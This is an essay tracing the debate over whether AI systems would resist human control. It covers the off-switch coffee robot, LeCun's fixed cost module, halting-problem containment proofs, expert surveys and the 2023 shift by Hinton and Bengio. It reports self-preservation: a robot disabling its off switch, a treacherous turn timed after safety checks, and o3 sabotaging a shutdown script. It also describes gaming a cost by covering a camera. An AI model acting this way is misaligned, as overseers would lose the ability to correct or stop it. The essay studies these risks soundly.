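In September 2019 LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on a *Scientific American* blog. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador also argued that because AI did not evolve by natural selection, it has no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it.

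That is a good answer to Warwick, who had expected machines to treat people as people treat other animals. But Omohundro had derived self-protection from an ordinary goal, without assuming an instinct. Russell made this point after LeCun shared the article on Facebook. A reader later saved the discussion under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

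Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human has a 1 per cent chance of stopping it, the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time without pressing the button and 100 per cent of the time if it presses it. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the robot would press the button, even with no hatred or wish for power.

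Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. If pressing the button gave other people a 5 per cent chance of destroying the robot before it delivered the coffee, the robot would do better to leave the human alone. So Russell's result holds only if pressing the button carries almost no risk for the robot. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to prevent this too, and he was right to, since people who can't reach the switch have lost control of the robot even if it never hurts anyone.

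Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that both sides should have debated how likely seeking power is to be a machine's best strategy, given the world it works in and the goals it might have. Russell had shown that it sometimes is and Zador that there are exceptions, but neither had shown which is more common.

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, so people build cars with brakes. He also wanted a way to add new terms to a machine's objective whenever it did something nobody had foreseen. He thought this would be easier than correcting people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while people need laws and education.

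Russell answered that companies already gave machines the wrong objectives. LeCun himself had mentioned that Facebook used to maximise clicks and then stopped. LeCun considered this a normal correction of a mistake, while Russell thought it showed that capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. Both descriptions are accurate. The example supports LeCun's view that people can fix an objective after it causes trouble, but Facebook's managers could fix this one only because the software could not stop them.

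LeCun also said that a coffee robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee. That is true if the task has a clear end, but not if the robot has to keep an office supplied for years. He also claimed that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for this general rule, and someone would still have to give the second machine the right objective.

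Bengio, trying to summarise the dispute, suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem of misaligned values would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell, because the remaining risk was existential. He also worried that greedy or careless people might release dangerous systems even if safe designs existed, a danger the coffee robot example does not cover.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Russell accepted that machines have no inborn wish to dominate, and Zador accepted that aligning a machine's values with people's was important and unsolved. LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective people could no longer change.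 Bengio explained in his last comment that this risk might grow as systems become more capable, because they can exploit gaps in their objectives more easily, do more damage with each mistake, and leave people less time to react.

### The fixed cost module

LeCun also argued that no AI system in 2019 was autonomous in the sense that mattered, because engineers trained each system in advance and it then carried out its task without pursuing an objective. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a design for machines that would pursue objectives, predicting the results of their possible actions and planning accordingly. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains how a part called the cost module guides the system's choices.

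The cost module gives each situation a number that represents the system's discomfort. One component, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable", so training can't change it. Designers can include in it a penalty for breaking limits they set on the system's behaviour. A second component, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future situations. The system tries to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run.

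Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a café. The short route uses 1 unit of energy but passes too close to a child, which adds a penalty of 100. The long route uses 3 units and passes nobody. The totals are 101 and 3, so the robot takes the long route. This is a more flexible version of Weld and Etzioni's planner, because a penalty can express how bad an outcome is, while their dont-disturb conditions could only forbid it.

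Making the cost unchangeable prevents the robot from learning to ignore it, but the cost still has to measure the right thing. If the penalty applies only when the robot's camera detects a child nearby, the robot could also lower its cost by covering the camera. The designers could penalise that as well, but they would be back to listing harms one by one.

The fixed cost also fits awkwardly with LeCun's insistence in 2019 that people must be able to update objectives. The two ideas are compatible if engineers can change the cost but training can't. But a planner that expects its engineers to raise the cost of what it is doing may have a reason to stop them, which is Omohundro's argument again. LeCun and Zador had argued that machines would have no survival instinct because nobody had given them one, but one of Meta AI's examples of discomfort is damage to the system itself, so the designers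 would be supplying something similar. A robot that avoids falling downstairs need not resist its off switch, as long as its designers don't count being switched off as damage.

Although Carey and LeCun came from different sides of the debate, Carey's small verified module and LeCun's fixed limits would both make the most important safeguard independent of what the machine learns. Carey was much less confident than LeCun that this would stop a capable machine from getting around the safeguard.

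### A proof from the halting problem

Some researchers argued that no safeguard could be certain to recognise danger. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues based their argument on a result Turing published in 1936. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021.

Turing's halting problem had asked whether one program could examine any other program and its input and always determine correctly whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. He proved that no such program can exist. If it did, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite. The second program would run forever if predicted to stop and stop if predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

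Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a similar checker that examines any program and its input and decides whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then harms people, so that it does harm only if T stops. A checker that was always right about harm could therefore always tell whether T stops. Turing had proved that no program can do that for every T, so this checker can't exist either.

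For example, T could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742, Christian Goldbach asked whether such a number exists. If the harmful step comes right after T, the checker has to answer Goldbach's question to determine whether the combined program is safe.

The proof is valid, but it applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. Engineers don't need one, because they can build a particular program in a way that makes it easy to check. Suppose a program controls two traffic lights at a crossing, and each can be red, amber or green. There are only nine combinations, so an engineer can go through all of the program's steps and prove that both lights are never green at once. Engineers can also use a checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe. Such a checker will block some harmless programs,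 but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has a certain property, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers. They thought it would be useless for a superintelligence, which would have to take the state of the whole world as input and be able to run any program. This practical worry is reasonable, because nobody has a precise definition of harm to people that would be as easy to check as two green lights, and a system that writes and runs new programs gives engineers more to verify each time. But even a severe practical difficulty doesn't prove impossibility.

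One of their own examples shows that particular cases can be settled even though the general problem is undecidable. To illustrate how hard such questions are, they pointed to tiny abstract machines with only five working states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof.

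The theorem also applies to ordinary computers. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, mostly without trouble. They doubted that this would hold for a superintelligence. Their doubt may be justified, but it is based on what such a machine could do, and the halting problem adds little support for it.

### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

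Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concluded in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He recognised that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result "only for arbitrary programs", so he also drew on arguments from many fields. He cited what he took to be a consensus among researchers that nobody can keep a powerful system confined, and quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered a system that leaks no information "impossible, or at least pointless".

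As with Vinge's prisoners, a tighter box makes the machine inside less useful, which is a good reason to expect companies to leave the box partly open. This incentive doesn't show that a partly open box always fails, and a long list of failed or incomplete safeguards doesn't prove that every future one will fail.

Yampolskiy's claim is also about full control, which people don't have over cars or aircraft either. Partial control is good enough for most technologies, but it may not be for machines whose failures nobody can undo. If a safeguard has a 99.9 per cent chance of working on each system, and its failures are independent, the chance that it works on all of 1,000 systems is about 37 per cent. If one failure were enough to cause a catastrophe, people could still lose control even though the engineers' reply to the undecidability proof would be correct.

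### Work since 2025

Later work on the off-switch game has confirmed its main result but kept the assumption that worried Carey, that the robot aims only to serve a person's interests. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a robot learn a person's taste in risotto from her sometimes imperfect choices between recipes. They found that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

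Developers don't build today's language models that way. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. It did so in some runs even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and the model posed no danger, but nobody had deliberately given it a survival instinct, so the results are evidence against the claim that resistance has to be programmed in. They don't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or had just learned in training to get past obstacles.

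LeCun and Bengio were still arguing about goals in 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February, Bengio said AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives, according to the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He had moved further from LeCun, whose design depends on giving machines the right goals and limits.

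*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines ideas from both camps. It gives a machine five scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. For example, if asking first earns 7 points and acting without asking loses 7, while the best and worst task results are only 2 points apart, the machine will always ask.

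In the original game, the robot asks only if it expects a useful answer, so it ignores a human who errs more than a third of the time. Nayebi's machine asks anyway, because asking has a value of its own. This makes control more reliable, but the machine would also defer to the toddler in the car. Nayebi proved that a machine can accept correction and still do more harm than good, so people must be alert enough to stop it when necessary.

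Carey's objection is still relevant. Nayebi showed that small errors in the scores lead to only a small chance of failure, but putting a plus sign in place of a minus sign is a large error. Developers would also have to train the machine to measure truthfulness and side effects accurately. Nayebi wrote that the available methods work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word), and that systems working for hours would need much richer training data.

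Nayebi also returned to the halting problem and proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary system will ever break these rules, for instance after an attacker has altered it. But a method can efficiently check whether the system will break them within a limited number of steps, which turns the engineers' reply into a definite procedure. If a system passes a check of its first 10,000 steps, there is still no guarantee about step 10,001, and a machine like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn would wait until after the check to break the rules.

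## 2016 to 2024: one survey asked four times

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running attempt to find out how many researchers expected people to lose control of AI. Etzioni had asked the AAAI fellows only about dates. AI Impacts carried out ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran all four rounds and kept most of the questions almost identical, so the results can be compared across years.

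### How the survey works

AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. In 2016 and 2022 these were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, as they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They kept the invitation vague so that people who worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. They also offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. Substantially more of the group offered money answered, so they extended the offer to everyone.

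Each person saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. This kept the survey short and let AI Impacts give different people different versions of a question and compare the answers.

AI Impacts has asked about catastrophe in four ways. In the outcomes question, as in Müller and Bostrom's, respondents divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects of HLMI, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three questions are about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent gets only one of them. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause this (the general question), that people's inability to control AI causes it (the control question), or that AI advances cause it within a century (the hundred-year question).

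The risk rows of the table give the median and then the mean, in per cent.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Invited | 1,634 | about 4,300 | 18,459 | 19,874 |
| Answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Outcomes question, "extremely bad" | 5 (median only) | 5 / 14 | 5 / 9 | no figure |
| General question | not asked | 5 / 15.7 | 5 / 16.2 | 10 / 18.3 |
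| Control question | not asked | 10 / 20.5 | 10 / 19.4 | no separate figure |
| Hundred-year question | not asked | not asked | 5 / 14.4 | no separate figure |
| Year by which HLMI is as likely as not | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

AI Impacts ran the last round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts excluded 472 of the 2,052 respondents from the analysis because it had invited them by mistake. The table's figures for that round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

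### Earlier dates

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get the dates in the last row, so those dates are not the middle answers. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2047 and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although neither of them thinks the chance is even.

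The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 round, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and another five years by the end of 2024.

The direction of this change is more certain than the dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for a year and the other half for a probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years from both versions of the question, so respondents probably came to expect HLMI sooner.

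AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI (doing every task better and more cheaply), which sounds like nearly the same event. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is so large. The respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would replace people, although AI Impacts told them not to.

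AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for those tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the expected date for AI being able to do everything moved 13 years earlier. Some respondents may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

### Hope and worry in the same people

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the median probabilities on the outcomes question were 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was also 5 per cent in the next two rounds.

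In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and more than half of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least a 5 per cent chance. Dividing the respondents into people who expect disaster and people who don't would therefore be a mistake.

Whether worry grew between 2022 and 2023 depends on the survey question. On the outcomes question, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" fell by about a third, from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. On the general question, the mean rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent.

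Many respondents accepted much of the dissenters' argument. In all three rounds up to 2023, the median respondent saw about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The hand-picked AAAI panel of 2009 had been much more sceptical.

The 2023 respondents also expected machines to be hard to predict. 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69 per cent that some would often surprise people. Of the eleven traits on the list, only taking actions to gain power had a median below an even chance. Omohundro's argument depends on that trait, which Wiener's argument about speed doesn't require.

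Since 2016, AI Impacts has also shown some respondents a summary of Russell's argument about wrongly stated objectives. In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. These answers are compatible, because a researcher may think, as Ng did, that nobody yet knows how to do useful work on the problem, or may expect ordinary research to make it easier later.

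More respondents were concerned about false information than about loss of control. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent in 2024 thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In the 2023 round, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A respondent could hold that view and still give AI a 5 per cent chance of ending human civilisation.

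Respondents agreed more about what to do, at least in general terms. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 47 per cent in 2016, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports, to 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. But AI Impacts counted work on making algorithms understandable and on policies for sharing AI's benefits as safety research, along with work on existential risks, so someone could want more of it without fearing a loss of control.

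In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 34 per cent said slower progress, and 29 per cent said the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent in 2024.

### The question about control

The control question is the closest to the disagreement between Wiener and Samuel, but its answers don't fit with those to the general question. In both 2022 and 2023 its median was 10 per cent, while the general question's was 5 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. A terrorist group could also use an obedient system to design a virus. The control question should have had the lower median, because one kind of AI catastrophe can't be more likely than AI catastrophe of any kind.

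No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. So the people who got the control question may just have happened to be more worried. A rough calculation shows how likely that is. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 the control question, and their answers had standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points. The standard error, roughly the difference between the two means that luck alone would typically produce, is

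√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The actual difference was 3.2 points, about 2.7 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys, and there was a gap in the same direction the year before. The wording therefore probably caused at least some of the difference.

Naming a cause can make an event easier to imagine and so seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break following an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The phrase "human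 inability to control future advanced AI systems" may similarly bring a story to mind, while "future AI advances" doesn't.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that people lose control of AI, and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. Her answer to the control question should be 10 per cent. But if she reads it as asking how likely catastrophe is once people have lost control, she will answer 40. A few such answers would raise the mean.

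The difference between the two medians makes the problem look bigger than it is. People like to answer in round numbers, so a few answers can move a median from 5 to 10. On the control question, about 340 of the 661 respondents (51.4 per cent) gave at least 10 per cent. If ten of them had answered 5 instead, the median would have been below 10.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the headline result from the 2024 round, that the median on the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Over the three catastrophe questions taken together, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Because only just over half gave 10 per cent or more, a small change in opinion could have moved the median by 5 points.

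A bigger inconsistency has received less attention. In 2023, the mean answer to the general question, about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, was 16.2 per cent. On the outcomes question, the mean for all "extremely bad" outcomes, which should include extinction and presumably most such disempowerment, was only 9 per cent. Different respondents can't explain the gap, because nearly everyone who answered the general question had also answered the outcomes question. The most likely explanation is the format, because people dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes can raise one only by lowering others.

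So the figures are too imprecise for some uses. For example, subtracting the answer to the control question from the answer to the general question doesn't give the risk from everything else, because the result for 2023 would be minus 3 per cent. The figures also don't show that researchers consider loss of control the main danger. But on all four differently worded questions, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

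### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The most common objection to ESPAI is that 85 per cent of those asked in 2023 didn't reply. When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* online, one reader objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk and may not have opened the survey.

Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argued that a 15 per cent response rate is normal for such a large survey, and noted that a similar survey from University College London got 4 per cent. That is a fair defence of her team's work, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal.

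Her evidence about who answered is more useful. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, which suggests that few of them quit over the questions about extinction because they thought AI risk was nonsense. About 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

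Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 report, that most groups responded at similar rates. But women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about one in ten of those invited were women, though, so this can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often. They gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than the others, so their lower response rate would have made the result look less worrying.

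Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. People who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they are worried about it. So activists can't have produced the 5 per cent median by answering in large numbers.

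This doesn't rule out a milder bias. On the outcomes question in 2023, 58 per cent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5 per cent or more. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, they would be slightly less than half of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 5 per cent. Their response rate would then be about 17 per cent, compared with 12 or 13 per cent for the rest. Comparing men with women or Asia with Europe wouldn't necessarily reveal such a difference.

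Only a much larger bias could explain away the worry. Suppose that only one in ten invited researchers would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. For 38 per cent of respondents to do so, those researchers must have been more than five times as likely to reply as their colleagues, which Grace's evidence makes very hard to believe. I therefore trust the finding that a substantial minority of conference authors see a serious risk much more than I trust the exact median.

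### The organisers and the wording of small numbers

Some critics suspect that the organisers' connections attracted people who agreed with them. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and some researchers would recognise its name. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations without a logo and others with different logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). About 8 or 9 per cent of people in each group replied before she sent reminders.

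Grace says that this wasn't a careful experiment. It could also have missed a bias, because a logo that attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics would skew the answers without changing the response rate. More reassuringly, the median for "extremely bad" was already 5 per cent in 2016, when few researchers had heard of AI Impacts. Grace also found medians of at least 5 per cent among people in industry and in academia, and among those who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia.

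Another objection is that people who write "5 per cent" may mean only that something is unlikely. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' answers depended on how the researchers asked the question. Some graduates first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They put the chance of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower than those asked for a percentage.

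Grace replied that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She added that many respondents gave 10 per cent or more, and that it would be strange if they had all meant tiny probabilities. Finally, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If a few comparisons with lightning were enough to change people's minds, those who had thought longest should have come across such comparisons and lowered their estimates.

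These replies work for respondents who have a definite belief and are only rounding it, but less well for someone who has never considered the question and picks 5 because it looks suitably small. Grace's own evidence shows that many respondents had hardly considered it. Those respondents gave the same median as everyone else, which is strong evidence that worried researchers didn't distort the sample, but also suggests that the number isn't based on much special knowledge. The respondents who had thought a lot about the question are not a perfect check either, because they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

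### What AI researchers know about the future

Even a perfect survey would only show what AI researchers believe, and they aren't known to be good at forecasting. Studies have found that experts often predict the future of their own subject badly. The respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth on many questions. One forecast moved by 13 years in fourteen months, so it can't have been very accurate both before and after the change.

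Grace accepts most of this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are better treated as a reason to study the question urgently than as numbers to act on. But she argues that people who decide whether to hurry or regulate a technology already rely on guesses about it, and that it is better to use the guesses of many well-informed people than those of whoever is in charge. The average of many poor guesses can also be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. This works best when people make different mistakes, so surveying more AI researchers won't help if most of them make the same one.

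Her other argument holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Journalists and some researchers had often claimed that nobody who really worked on AI was worried about it. ESPAI is direct evidence against that claim because it measures what researchers think, though it is much weaker evidence about whether they are right to worry.

### What the replies leave open

Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear what sort of catastrophe respondents had in mind. The questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and she has some evidence that few people were thinking mainly of extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. So it would overstate their answers to say that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

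The response rate has also fallen in every round, from 21 to 10 per cent, so the people who don't answer matter more than they used to. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve out of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. One of their concerns was that long-term risks were getting attention at the expense of problems in society now. Twelve people are too few to estimate how many researchers decline because of their opinions, but their answers show that some do.

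The most important gap in the survey may be staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reported that the researchers who ran the 2024 round think such staff are probably underrepresented. Giving extra weight to the few who answered can't correct for this, because staff who are still allowed to publish may do different work from those who aren't. It is also unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the estimates.

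## 2023 to spring 2026: the public split among senior researchers

The AI Impacts surveys show that many researchers came to expect powerful machines sooner, but not why. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly changed their minds in the spring of 2023 and explained their reasons. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun looked at the same new systems and saw no reason for alarm, so the disagreement was among people who understood the technology.

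### Hinton and the copies that pool their learning

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain.

His main reason was the way digital systems share what they learn. A neural network stores what it learns in weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, give each copy different data, and calculate how that data should change the weights. They then average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy benefits from data it never processed. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people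 who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

People can't copy what they know directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same connections. They have to put it into words, which is slow. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives the speed of speech as 39 bits per second. At that rate, sending the weights of a network with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years, while a cable that carries 100 billion bits per second would take less than three minutes.

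Hinton also pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. The language models of 2023 had perhaps a trillion, yet they contained far more knowledge than any one person has, so he suspected that they had a better way of learning. But they had processed more text than anyone could read in hundreds of lifetimes, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that. The models' wide knowledge therefore doesn't show that they learn better from the same experience.

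Fast sharing also does not make a machine disobedient. To connect greater intelligence to loss of control, Hinton used Omohundro's argument that gaining more control helps with almost any goal, so the objections to that argument apply to him too. His timetable had changed most. He had thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May he wrote that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

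### Bengio's deadline

Bengio had read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood why a superhuman machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous. But he thought, much as Ng had said, that human-level machines were decades or centuries away and would probably work so differently from existing ones that nobody could yet design safety measures for them. So he was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

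When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its failures did. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. This surprised him because he had argued in his own papers that reasoning would require new ingredients, and he was working on an approach that might supply them. He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

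That is a lot of confidence for someone who had just concluded that his previous estimate was badly wrong. But his reason for acting doesn't depend on the exact figure. Suppose it takes 15 years to learn how to control such machines. If they are 50 years away, researchers could wait 35 years before starting, but if they are 10 years away, researchers are already five years late.

Bengio also worried about AI systems that pursue goals. A program called AutoGPT had shown that people could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues a goal on the internet. So even if a company released a system that only answered questions, its customers might turn it into an agent. After reading more about safety research, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

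According to TIME, Bengio took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He thought that wanting to see his own work as good had made it easy to ignore the danger. The same may be true of some of his colleagues, but that can't settle who is right, since people who have publicly warned of a danger also have a reason to keep believing in it. Bengio warned both sides about such biases and included himself.

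Bengio also gave an example of how two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought a cautious scientist should play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would happen and preparing for it. Bengio considered Fermi's attitude suitable for making scientific claims and Szilard's for making decisions. This reasoning justifies precautions against a danger nobody can prove, but not every precaution, because some are expensive and may not work.

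### Why others were not persuaded

LeCun gave his reasons in an interview with The Hub in June 2023. He said recent progress had surprised the public, but that researchers had seen most of it coming two or three years earlier. He called AI safety an engineering problem. He argued that nobody had invented a design for human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to build weaker systems first, test them in isolation, and improve them gradually. He said they would not build machines they couldn't make safe, just as people had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

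Engineers made jets remarkably safe, but they learned a great deal from crashes, none of which stopped them from fixing the next aircraft. Comparing AI to jets assumes that people will also be able to fix AI after it fails. The nuclear car is a better example because people gave up a promising technology before it caused a disaster. LeCun thought there was no incentive to build dangerous machines because nobody would want them, but customers may buy a product that mostly endangers other people.

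LeCun sounded confident, but much of his reassurance depended on a forecast about which technology would succeed. He conceded that language models like the one behind ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would still be unsafe if making them bigger produced human-level intelligence. He didn't believe it would, and bet that such models would disappear within five years. In spring 2026, with two years of the bet left, the leading companies were still building their best systems on them. LeCun had his own design for a safer machine, with the built-in limits he had proposed in 2022, but he said he didn't know whether it worked because nobody had built it.

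Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that superhuman machines were close. She had argued in 2019 that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to see what people meant by an order. Hibbard had made the same objection to Yudkowsky, and the same reply applies. A machine may understand what people want without having that as its goal. Her argument about evidence is stronger. A language model that passes an exam designed for people may have seen similar questions in training or used shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Good exam results are therefore weak evidence that human-level AI is close, though they don't show that it is far away.

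Ng's opinion had hardly changed since 2015. In December 2023 he described trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that people cause them. It never used the command. The result is mildly reassuring about GPT-4, but almost nobody thought GPT-4 could take over the world. Ng also argued that AI could help people survive pandemics and climate change, so slowing it down would be dangerous too, which anyone who wants a long pause has to take into account.

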